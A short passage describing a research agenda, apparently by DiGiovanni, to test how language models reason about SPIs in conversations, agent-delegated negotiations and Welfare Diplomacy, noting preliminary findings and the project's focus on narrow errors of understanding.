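The researchers plan to start with conversations, then negotiations between AI agents that delegate to other agents, and then more elaborate environments such as Welfare Diplomacy, a variant of the board game Diplomacy. They also want to test whether giving a model good material about SPIs improves its behaviour. The agenda cites one preliminary example of a failure but no failure rates. DiGiovanni reports anecdotally that current models are mostly poor at reasoning about SPIs, even with substantial context, though they help with some tasks.

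DiGiovanni expects that clear failures may appear in only a small fraction of high-stakes prompts, and it is uncertain how much they would reveal about more capable systems. A model that endorses a rigid demand at a user's request may just be following instructions, so the tests would have to distinguish this from a failure to see what the demand rules out. He also warns that training against these failures could have large unwanted effects on how models bargain, so the project focuses on narrow errors of understanding rather than on how tough a model should be.
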